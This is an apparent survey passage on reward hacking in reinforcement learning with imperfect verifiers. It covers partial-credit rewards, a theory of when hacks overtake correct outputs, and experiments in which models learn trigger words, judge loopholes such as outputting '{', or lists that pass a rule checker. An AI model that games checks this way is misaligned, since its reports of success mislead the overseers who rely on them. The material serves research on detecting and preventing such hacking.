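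$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1-\beta+2\beta s & \text{if accepted} \\ -\alpha+2\alpha s & \text{if rejected} \end{cases}$$

A rejected answer scores at most α and an accepted one at least 1 − β, so no rejected answer can outscore an accepted one as long as α + β is below 1. The method's definition allows α and β to be as high as 1, which would let the ranges overlap, but in the main experiments both were 0.05 or 0.1.

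This preserves the order of the verdicts, which matches the order of correctness only if the checker is exact. The next table shows whether a wrong output can score strictly higher than a correct one for the same prompt. Every row except the last assumes that partial credit is too small to overturn a verdict.

| Design | Exact checker | Only rejections sound | Only acceptances sound |
|---|---|---|---|
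| Pass or fail, no partial credit | no | no | no |
| Partial credit among rejected outputs | no | no | yes |
| Partial credit among accepted outputs | no | yes | no |
| Partial credit within both groups, as in HERO | no | yes | yes |
| Weighted sum of verdict and heuristic score | yes, if the heuristic can outweigh the verdict | yes | yes |

If a checker's rejections are sound, everything it rejects is wrong, so partial credit among the failures can't put a wrong output above a correct one. Partial credit therefore suits valid tests, which reject only wrong outputs. If a checker's acceptances are sound, everything it accepts is correct, and the safe place for graded scores is among the outputs that pass. When training a prover, for example, graded scores could favour shorter proofs. But these scores provide no training signal when every output in a group fails.

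The safest place for partial credit isn't always the most useful one. On a set of mathematics answers that are hard to check, the checker Tao and colleagues used accepted no wrong answers but rejected 31.6% of correct ones. The table would therefore put the graded scores among the accepted answers. They tried each option with Qwen3-4B-Base, training on easily checked problems:

| Reward-model scores used | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
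|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Among accepted answers | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Among rejected answers | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Within both groups | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Scores among the rejected answers helped more. They let the model learn from groups where every answer is rejected, and they can partly make up for false rejections if the reward model rates the wrongly rejected answers highly. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, so the 3.2 points between the two middle rows amount to eight problems. Weighted sums of the verdict and the reward model's score did worse than HERO, scoring at most 58.7 on the easily checked tests and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math. With a different starting model, OctoThinker-8B, however, HERO scored 28.4 on HardVerify-Math, against 31.6 for the checker alone.

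When the checker rejects a whole group, the update depends only on the reward model's scores. A small α doesn't weaken their effect, just as shrinking the partial credit made no difference for the eight failed programs. When Tao and colleagues trained with a reward model alone on problems that are hard to check, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to almost zero.

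Training can stall even when the reward ranks outputs perfectly. In the numerical example above, the mediocre output scored 0.8 and the best one 1, and training still moved towards the mediocre one first. Training reinforces a failure when it scores above the group's average. Take a group of eight with one correct output, five half-right ones and two that are entirely wrong. With half credit, the average is 0.44 and each half-right output gets a positive advantage (+0.21). With HERO's narrowest setting and an exact checker, the correct output scores 0.95, the average is at least 0.075 and no failure scores above 0.05, so training makes all seven failures less likely. The margin is smaller in larger groups. With 16 outputs, α and β at 0.1 and a single accepted output, the average can fall below 0.1, in which case the best failure gains probability again.

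## Why accepting every correct output does not prevent reward hacking

Valid tests reject only wrong programs, so a model trained on them never loses reward for writing a correct one. But the model can still learn to write wrong programs that pass, because a real test suite accepts the same ones every time. The theory of random errors does not cover this case, because it assumes that all wrong outputs have the same chance of passing. Under that assumption, a verifier with no false rejections has a positive J unless it accepts every wrong output, and a positive J means that training reduces errors. Moya and colleagues instead analyse a verifier that accepts every correct output and also a fixed set of wrong ones.

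### Three groups of outputs

Every output belongs to one of three groups: correct outputs (G), wrong outputs that the verifier accepts (H, for hacks), and rejected outputs (N). Training changes the probabilities of the groups, p_G, p_H and p_N, but not which group an output belongs to. The probability that the verifier accepts an output is p = p_G + p_H, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is q = p_H / p.

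With a pass-or-fail reward, the model's average reward is the fraction of its outputs that pass. If hacks are incorrect outputs that pass, a model that writes 60% correct outputs and 10% hacks has the same average reward, 0.7, as one that writes 10% correct outputs and 60% hacks, so the training objective doesn't favor either model.

Correctness is p_G = p(1 − q), so it depends on both acceptance and the wrong share. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the wrong share rises from 20% to 30%. Correctness then goes from 48% to 49%. If the wrong share rises to 40% instead, correctness falls to 42%, although the reward is the same. In general, correctness falls when

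$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted outputs are hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs.

To find out when training leads there, Moya and colleagues assume that the model's parameters follow the exact slope of p in tiny steps, so acceptance never falls. They prove that training passes from one policy to another with higher reward and lower correctness if and only if the inequality holds at some moment. The inequality therefore identifies the runs in which hacking happens. The 2022 definition of hackability requires only that two such policies exist, and Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

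### What makes the wrong share grow

For each group S, let s_S be the slope of log p_S with respect to the model's parameters. This is the direction that increases the group's probability fastest in proportion to its current size. Let z = log(p_H / p_G), which rises whenever the wrong share rises. If g is the slope of p, the parameters move along g, and

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (s_H - s_G)\cdot g$$

There are two ways to write g. Since p = p_G + p_H, it equals p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H]. Since p = 1 − p_N, it also equals −(1 − p)s_N. Multiplying the first expression by 1 − p, the second by p, and adding them gives

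$$g = p(1-p)\,\bigl[(1-q)s_G + q\,s_H - s_N\bigr]$$

Substituting this into the equation for z gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Bigl[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{overlap}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{pull}}\Bigr]$$

The pull, which the paper calls hack bias, comes from hacks that the model already writes and the verifier already rewards. It is never negative and is proportional to the wrong share. As hacks become more common, they contribute more to each update.

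The overlap, or "correctness-to-hack leakage", depends on how the model represents the task. Moving in the direction s_G − s_N makes correct outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. If this also makes hacks more likely relative to correct outputs, the overlap is positive and the wrong share grows. If it makes them less likely, the overlap is negative and can outweigh the pull towards hacks.

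Both terms change as the model does, so the formula gives the direction of change at one moment and not the final result.

### The simplest case

Suppose there is one output in each group, and each has its own logit. Raising one logit then affects the other outputs only because the probabilities must add up to 1. In this case the overlap is −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 2, so

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

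If the correct output has probability 0.10, the hack 0.02 and the rejected output 0.88, then p, the total probability of accepted outputs, is 0.12, and q, the hack's share of that total, is one sixth. The growth rate is 0.12 × 0.88 × (−2/3), or about −0.070, so the wrong share shrinks. It would grow only if the hack made up more than half of the accepted outputs.

The result is therefore a race that the more common accepted output wins. Solving the equations for the rest of training gives these probabilities:

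| Acceptance | Accepted output that starts at 10% | Accepted output that starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 0.9% |

If the output that starts at 10% is correct, training works well despite the faulty verifier. If that output is the hack, correctness first doubles to 4% and then falls to 0.9%, while the reward rises throughout. An early improvement in correctness is therefore not evidence that the verifier is safe to train on.

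Zhang's results with incomplete unit tests fit the favourable case. Only about 8.8% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, and false acceptances did not become more common during training.

The threshold of one half depends on each group containing only one output. Suppose the 10% of correct probability is spread evenly over 100 different outputs, while the 2% of hacks is a single output. The hack is now the most common accepted output, and z grows at 0.88 × (0.02 − 0.001), or about +0.017. By the time acceptance reaches 99%, the wrong share has risen from 17% to about 53%. A shortcut that the model always writes the same way can therefore overtake correct answers that start out more common in total but are more varied. In a real model, rewordings of an answer tend to become more likely together, so the number of distinct approaches probably matters more than the number of wordings.

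The outcome also depends on the update rule. Plain gradient ascent, which Moya and colleagues assume, favours common outputs because it changes their logits faster. Under the natural policy gradient, the change in an output's logit depends only on its reward. The formulas in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) imply that the probabilities of two outputs with equal rewards then stay in the same ratio. From the starting point above, wrong outputs would remain one sixth of the rewarded outputs, and the model would end up correct 83% of the time, with no further reward to gain.

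GRPO behaves more like plain gradient ascent. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that when GRPO gives two outputs the same positive advantage, the more likely one is expected to increase its lead over the other, and to do so faster as the gap widens. The paper studies how one correct solution crowds out others, but its proof uses only the rewards, so it applies equally to a correct output and a hack.

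The output that GRPO settles on depends partly on chance in sampling. In a simulation by Lochab and colleagues, all the correct outputs started out equally likely, but GRPO still settled on an arbitrary one. If a correct output and a hack started out equally likely, GRPO could settle on either. Rare outputs are at a further disadvantage because most groups contain none of them.

### When outputs share parameters

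In a language model, the same weights produce every output, and the threshold can then be far from one half.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight prompts, each with 16 correct outputs, 16 hacks and 16 rejected outputs. Four numbers describe each output. The first has the same average for correct outputs and hacks, and distinguishes both from rejected outputs. The second averages −1 for correct outputs and +1 for hacks. Acceptance started at two thirds and the wrong share at 30%. The researchers then changed only the average of the second number for rejected outputs.

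| Rejected outputs' average | Overlap | Pull | Wrong share grows if above | Correctness as reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (near correct outputs) | +1 | 1.2 | 0% | rises briefly, then falls |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | 25% | rises, then falls |
| +0.5 (nearer to hacks) | −3 | 1.2 | 75% | rises throughout |

The table gives the overlap, pull and threshold at the start of training. All three runs began with the same accepted outputs in the same proportions. When the rejected outputs resemble correct ones, training moves the model away from both and towards the hacks. This could easily happen on a hard task, where most rejected outputs may be genuine attempts with one mistake. The model then learns to avoid such attempts, including the few that succeed. If most rejected outputs are instead failed shortcuts, avoiding them moves the model towards real solutions.

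In the middle row's setting, the result also depended on the initial share of wrong outputs. When that share was 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. A small neural network that learned its own representation of the outputs showed the same three patterns.

So a low initial rate of false acceptances is reassuring only if the overlap is sufficiently negative. Nobody can calculate the overlap from the verdicts alone, because s_G and s_H depend on which accepted outputs are correct.

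### A verifier that checks the last two digits

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule given in the prompt. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, for example, then 122112 becomes 211212212112. The verifier checks only the answer's format and its last two digits. For each prompt, it accepts the correct answer and 1,023 wrong ones.

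Each prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right two digits but has at least one mistake in the first ten, so copying the hint is a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, sampling eight answers to each of two prompts per round. They applied no penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The table shows results on test prompts, with the GRPO rows averaged over five runs.

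| Training mixture (correct / copied / rejected) | Stage | Correct | Hacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40 | before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | after GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | before GRPO | 31.2% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | after GRPO | 0.5% | 98.3% | 98.8% |

After 320 sampled answers, hacks had replaced nearly all the correct answers. With the first mixture, J was 0.44 at the start, so the theory of random errors would have predicted an improvement. By the end, J had fallen to about 0.01, because the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer the model still wrote.

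The experiment confirms that the mechanism works with sampled outputs and an ordinary optimiser, not only with exact slopes. It is weaker evidence about how often hacking happens in practice. The researchers taught the model to copy hints and put a hint in every prompt, so hacks made up 56% or 61% of accepted answers before GRPO began, above the threshold for the simplest case. A harder test of the theory would be a language-model run in which hacks start out rare, which the experiment doesn't include.

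### Why the verdicts can't expose the hacks

During the digit experiment, the reward curve showed acceptance rising to 99%. The same curve would indicate success if the task's author cared only about the last two digits. Moya and colleagues turn this observation into three impossibility results.

The training record is everything that training produces: the prompts, outputs, verdicts, parameters, probabilities and slopes. If rejections are sound, every rejected output must be wrong, but the record is compatible with any labelling of the accepted outputs as correct or wrong.

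Changing which accepted outputs are truly correct doesn't change the training record. Suppose two runs differ only in this respect, starting from the same model and using the same random choices. At the first step, both runs draw the same prompt and sample the same output. The verifier returns the same verdict, so the update is the same too. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two records are identical however long training lasts.

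Take a verifier that accepts outputs A and B and rejects everything else. The three results compare different labellings of A and B:

- **Detection.** In one labelling A and B are both correct, and in another B is a hack. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither. If it makes random choices, its chance of catching the hack equals its chance of a false alarm.
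- **Identification.** Suppose the monitor also knows that exactly one of the two is a hack. It still can't tell which, because the record is the same either way. Under at least one of the two labellings, its chance of mislabelling a given output is at least one half.
- **Selective reduction.** The aim is to make hacks less likely without making correct outputs less likely. If B is the hack, B's probability must fall and A's must not. If A is the hack, the reverse must happen. No single update can do both, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee success in both cases.

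The last result also covers the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, which can limit how much hacking increases. If the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model is from the reference, is at most 0.02, the two models' probabilities of a hack can differ by at most 10 percentage points. But the same limit applies to correct outputs, so a penalty this tight also prevents most of the improvement that training is meant to bring.

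*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) used a similar swap to prove a broader result. Every true reward has an opposite that produces the same observations under a matching pattern of errors. In the worst case, any agent therefore loses at least half as much true reward as the worst possible agent does. The paper's example is a robot that receives the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The rewards alone don't show whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

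Their theorem allows any pattern of errors. Moya and colleagues show that reward hacking can still occur under a partial guarantee that every rejected output is incorrect. Training reinforces the accepted outputs, and this guarantee does not ensure that those are correct.

### What outside knowledge can do

The impossibility results concern guarantees that hold for every possible labelling. A monitor can still work well on a particular task if its designer knows something that rules some labellings out. In the digit task, knowing that all twelve digits matter is enough. Everitt and colleagues also looked for a solution in richer feedback. Audits provide such feedback directly, since someone checks a sample of accepted outputs against the true answer. The section on repairing rewards describes a correction based on audits.

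*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) gives an example of knowledge that can be built into the verifier. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the prompt. It accepts every correct rule, but it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name.

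Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model against this verifier for about 500 steps. They also scored its outputs with a stricter check that renames all the trains and cars before applying the rule, so that a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. When the researchers trained a second copy with the stricter check as its reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

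Both checks accept every correct rule, so the improvement came entirely from removing false acceptances. Helff and colleagues could write the stricter check because they knew that a train's name has nothing to do with its direction. They could not have established this from the original verifier's verdicts, however many they collected. The stricter check can still accept some wrong outputs. For example, a rule that lists the full description of every eastbound train uses no names, so it would pass as long as no westbound train fits one of the descriptions.

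## Experiments in which wrong outputs are rewarded

In theory, a model trained with a verifier that accepts some wrong outputs can end up writing mostly correct outputs or mostly wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The outcome depends on how common each kind is at the start of training and how similar the two kinds are. Egashira and colleagues tested this on decimal arithmetic by deliberately adding errors to an otherwise exact verifier.

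A typical problem was 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each of up to 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so its rejections were sound, but it also accepted wrong answers that had a planted trigger. A trigger is a feature of an output that makes a verifier err and that a model can learn to produce or avoid. In some runs the trigger was a word, such as "python", anywhere in the output. In others it was closeness to the right answer. An oracle, a trusted measure of correctness, recorded real accuracy but did not affect the reward.

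| Wrong answers that the verifier accepted | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of them, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those within 100% of the right answer | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Models rewarded for the word "python" lost the ability to do the task. They wrote code that looked like Python, made up its output, and gave that as the answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly.

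The "Certainly" and near-miss runs plateaued because nearly all outputs earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every near miss the models wrote. Making the tolerance ten times tighter gained only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo.

A plateau in accuracy does less lasting damage than a collapse. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the test problems, close to the 91.0% for clean training, while the one trained on "python" solved 4.0%. But the "Certainly" run may not have taught Qwen much arithmetic. The untrained model's accuracy was 20.6% with ordinary sampling and 53.3% with less random sampling, so much of the trained model's rise to 64.3% could come from more consistent output.

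The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it depended on what the model tended to output before training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced "python" during training, so it learned as well as it would have with an exact verifier.

### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

To explain why two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

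$$C(t) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of sampled outputs that contain the trigger, and a₁ to aₙ are the advantages those outputs would get under an exact reward. In the earlier group of eight outputs, the two correct ones each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones each had −0.58. A trigger that appears in both correct outputs and two wrong ones has a conditional advantage of +0.58. For a trigger in one correct output and three wrong ones, the value is 0, because those four outputs are exactly as accurate as the whole group. For a trigger that appears only in wrong outputs, the value is −0.58.

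The researchers then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word triggers, all of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them illustrate the main outcomes:

| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | uses the phrase while adding correctly |
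| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | uses the phrase while adding correctly |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | repeats the prompt and never answers |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | solves the problem without the phrase |

A trigger with a positive conditional advantage leads to a plateau even if it is fairly rare, because it becomes more common as the model learns to answer correctly. A trigger with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse if it is common at the start, but tends to disappear if it is rare.

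Egashira and colleagues say that rare, harmful triggers disappear because the true reward doesn't reinforce them. That can't be the whole explanation, because training never used the true reward, and the verifier accepted every output that contained the trigger. The competition between accepted outputs described in the previous section probably matters more. About 16% of OLMo's outputs were correct at the start, so correct answers were much more common than a trigger found in 6% of outputs and could displace it.

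The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" made the verifier accept a wrong answer only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word, and training was close to normal. Conditional advantage can't explain this, because its formula uses only the exact reward, which doesn't depend on the verifier's behaviour. A simpler explanation is that, at 50%, a wrong answer with the word receives an average reward of 0.5, so solving the problem gives a higher average reward once the model is right more than half the time without the word.

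### Why a narrower tolerance did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also halved the near-miss range, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the right one or only below it. This verifier made fewer errors at the start than the full-range verifier, but it produced worse models, especially with OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 1,000 and the model's answers are spread evenly within 50 of some central value. If that value is 1,000, a verifier that accepts anything from 900 to 1,100 accepts every answer, so moving the centre can't increase the reward. A verifier that accepts only 1,000 to 1,100 accepts half of the answers when the centre is 1,000 and all of them when it is 1,050, so it rewards the model for overestimating. The wider range stops rewarding improvement once the model is close, but it doesn't push the model away from the right answer.

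The same could happen with a safety limit in a specialised domain. If a checker accepts any drug dose up to 10% below the correct one but none above it, a model trained with that checker may learn to underdose.

### Which weakness a model finds first

Real verifiers have many weaknesses at once. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines language-model judges that sometimes accept an answer that is only "{" or "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi describe an earlier training run against such a judge in which 94.26% of outputs ended up as "Thought Process:".

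Lyu and colleagues predicted which weakness a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model writes a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of outputs and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A pattern that appears in 3% of outputs and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about 4.6 times, so the model should exploit it first, even though the judge rejects it 40% of the time and the other pattern only 10%.

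The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and seven judges. The model almost never wrote these patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 outputs), so in most runs they first taught it 14 of them at different rates. The model then exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. Multiplying the judge's acceptance rate for each pattern by the rate at which the model wrote it identified the first pattern exploited in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6, and the model's rate alone in 2.

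A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another with a lower accuracy of 0.933 accepted "{" on only 13%, and the model exploited it in one run of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time. On these problems, an accepted "{" is often the only accepted output in its group, so it gets a very large advantage. On easy problems, several correct answers in the group are also rewarded, so the advantage is smaller.

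Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a pattern similar to conditional advantage. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical prompts, using a judge deliberately biased to give a bonus for a feature such as particular words or self-praise. For each feature they calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following prompts, hacking began at step 116 for a feature with a ratio of 1.09, at step 301 for one with 0.86 and at step 478 for one with 0.53. The order was the same on the medical prompts. The model never exploited two of the eight bonuses, perhaps because it rarely wrote the features they rewarded.

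### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues have an unintended weakness. The ordinary check accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains instead of giving a rule. Only the stricter check, which renames the trains, rejects such an answer.

Besides using the puzzles for training, Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 of them to existing models. The table shows results on the 250 hardest. The last column is the sum of the two before it, which is the score under the ordinary check.

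| Model | Real rule | List that passes the ordinary check | Score on the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The ordinary check would rank the three GPT-5 models in reverse order of their real ability. Some of the lists also looked like general rules. Instead of naming the eastbound trains, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any one of several cars, and it took one of those cars from each eastbound train.

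Models resorted to lists mainly when the puzzles were hard. Together they wrote 40 lists on the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 on the harder half. More computing also led to more lists. GPT-5 Mini wrote none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Helff and colleagues attribute this behaviour to RLVR because the models they believe were trained without it never wrote a list that passed. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models, and Olmo 3 32B, which did have RLVR training, wrote no lists either. Olmo 3.1, which had a longer run of the same training, wrote 13.

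Their training experiment, described in the previous section, is stronger evidence because its two runs differed only in the verifier, and a lasting gap opened only in the run that used the ordinary check. In that run, the stricter score levelled off but did not fall.

### Leaky unit tests that did little harm

Zhang looked for the same effect with ordinary unit tests and did not find it. He trained two sets of models on the same 250 MBPP tasks, one rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extended tests. Each set had five runs of 400 steps. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct.

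Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than models trained on the stricter reward. On 292 held-out tasks scored with extended tests, they finished 0.20 points behind (90% interval from 0.74 behind to 0.42 ahead). Both sets of models scored about two points above the untrained model, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small difference between them.

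The earlier audit found that nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests had real bugs, so some of the extra reward went to bad code. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extended ones, so all of the positive advantage in those groups went to suspect code.

But several findings suggest that the models did not learn to exploit the tests. The share of false acceptances was at its long-run level from the first few steps, whereas it would have grown if the models had been learning to exploit the tests. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, and for 9 of the 11 recurring ones, their wrong-but-passing programs gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. The trained models also didn't settle on one trick, since all 55 buggy programs on the task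 with the most confirmed bugs were different. Zhang concludes that the tests select errors the model already makes and do not introduce new ones.

A buggy program that passes the tests gets no larger advantage than a correct one in the same group. The range of problems on which a trick works probably also affects how strongly training reinforces it. Writing "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, so each training step reinforced the same habit. A program that mishandles negative numbers passes only when the tests omit them, and on most tasks it gains nothing over a correct program.

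Zhang trained two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, for 800 steps to check whether exploitation needed more time. False acceptances showed no sustained growth in either. The result is firmer for DeepSeek-Coder, since the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. All three models were small and wrote short programs, so the result may not carry over to stronger models or longer tasks.

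### Choosing among outputs without training

A verifier can also reward wrong outputs without changing the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N outputs and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest.

The simplest way to use a pass-or-fail verifier is to keep sampling until an output passes. Suppose a model writes a correct program 2% of the time and a wrong one that passes 3% of the time. The first program to pass is correct 40% of the time, however many attempts it takes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that such errors become more likely as sampling continues, because the model solves the easy tasks in a few attempts and only the hard ones remain. If accepting a wrong program does enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero.

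For verifiers that give a graded score, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive a simple law. Let G be an output's true score and P the verifier's score. Assume that both follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. If i* is the output with the highest P, then

$$E[G_{i^*}] = \rho\,E\bigl[\max_i P_i\bigr]$$

The highest of 100 such scores averages about 2.51. Selecting from 100 outputs with a perfect verifier therefore raises true quality by an average of about 2.51 standard deviations. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 gains half as much, which a perfect verifier could achieve with only six outputs. In this model, a poor verifier wastes computation, but increasing N is never harmful. Random errors in training similarly slow learning without changing its direction, as long as J is positive.

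Verifiers with systematic errors can do worse than this law predicts. In a small test, Reddy M and Karmakar built short programs from six arithmetic operations and scored each by the share of eight examples it matched. One verifier ran the programs. They call it sound, but here it is exact, because the task is only to match the examples. The other, a learned verifier, was a simple statistical model that predicted the score from the program's text. A random program scored 0.079 on average. With 2,048 programs to choose from, the exact verifier's pick scored 0.831 and the learned verifier's 0.104. The learned verifier did better with about 512 programs, so adding more made its picks worse, though still slightly better than random.

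The decline did not recur in a larger test with about ten billion possible programs. There the weak verifier's choices levelled off at a score of about 0.19, while a stronger learned verifier's choices were still improving at 4,096 candidates, where they scored 0.357.

Real judges showed the same effect, but more weakly. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Python programs without running them. Its choices scored 84% as high as the best program available when it had two candidates, and 73% as high when it had 32. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fall from 86% to 82% could be due to chance. The programs came from ordinary sampling, and the model that wrote them had not been trained to fool a judge. Even so, Haiku's largest overestimate of a program's score in each set of 32 averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

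Training can do more damage than selection because it changes which outputs the model writes. Reddy M and Karmakar also used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, with a fixed learned verifier as the reward. The average score given by the verifier rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The score from running the programs peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, as the model switched to very short, useless outputs. The verifier may not explain the whole fall, because the score also dropped from 0.687 to 0.460 in a run that used the test results as the reward. Each setup was run only once.

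### Exploitability and error rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the verifier's errors. The clearest example comes from the arithmetic experiments, where Qwen reached 82.2% when the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but 0.6% when the only wrong answers it accepted were those containing a particular word. Zhang's unit tests also fit this conclusion, since they accepted the same wrong programs every time but there was no general trick for the model to learn.

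Error rates still matter among errors of the same kind, as the experiments with random errors showed.

The finding is harder to apply before training than after it. The survey calls an error exploitable if the model can produce the error's trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and in most of the studies this became clear only after a model had done so. Lyu and colleagues predicted exploitation, but with one small model that they had mostly taught the patterns beforehand.

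The survey compares the direction of effects, not their size, because the studies differ too much in their models and training budgets. Most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use Qwen, which could also bias the conclusion. In one of the few comparisons across model families, researchers trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained hacking, then applied reinforcement learning. The two models that then hacked heavily were both Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size, hacked little or not at all.

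## Formal checkers: proofs, verified programs and plans

A unit test shows that a program is correct on one input, while a formal checker can establish that a program is correct on every input, that each step of a proof follows, or that a plan reaches its goal. These results are relative to a formal specification, and the checker cannot check whether that specification matches what its author meant.

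To use the proof checker Lean, someone first translates a mathematical problem into a formal statement. A model then writes a proof, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so it won't catch a mistake in the translation.

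Dafny is a programming language in which programmers can specify what each method requires of its inputs (the precondition) and guarantees about its outputs (the postcondition). Dafny turns the program and these conditions into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. VAL, a plan validator, goes through a plan one action at a time, checking that each action is possible at that point and that the goal is satisfied at the end.

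| Checker | What it checks | Formal specification | How an accepted output can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | a proof | the theorem's formal statement | the statement differs from the original problem |
| Dafny | a program | conditions on inputs and outputs | the conditions leave out part of the task |
| VAL | a plan | the possible actions, starting state and goal | the description leaves out a real constraint, such as fuel |
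| Alive2 | an optimised function | the function before optimisation | the original has a bug, or the two differ beyond what Alive2 checks |

Lean and VAL are close to exact when measured against the specification alone, because checking a finished proof or plan is mechanical. Dafny has to find much of the proof itself, so it can reject a correct program, although its acceptances are sound. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) notes that Dafny's solver sometimes fails to confirm valid specifications. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, to formulas containing "for all" or "there exists", which often make the solver time out or return "unknown".

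### How a constant function passes

Suppose the author of this Dafny method wants the absolute value of x:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  y := 0;
}
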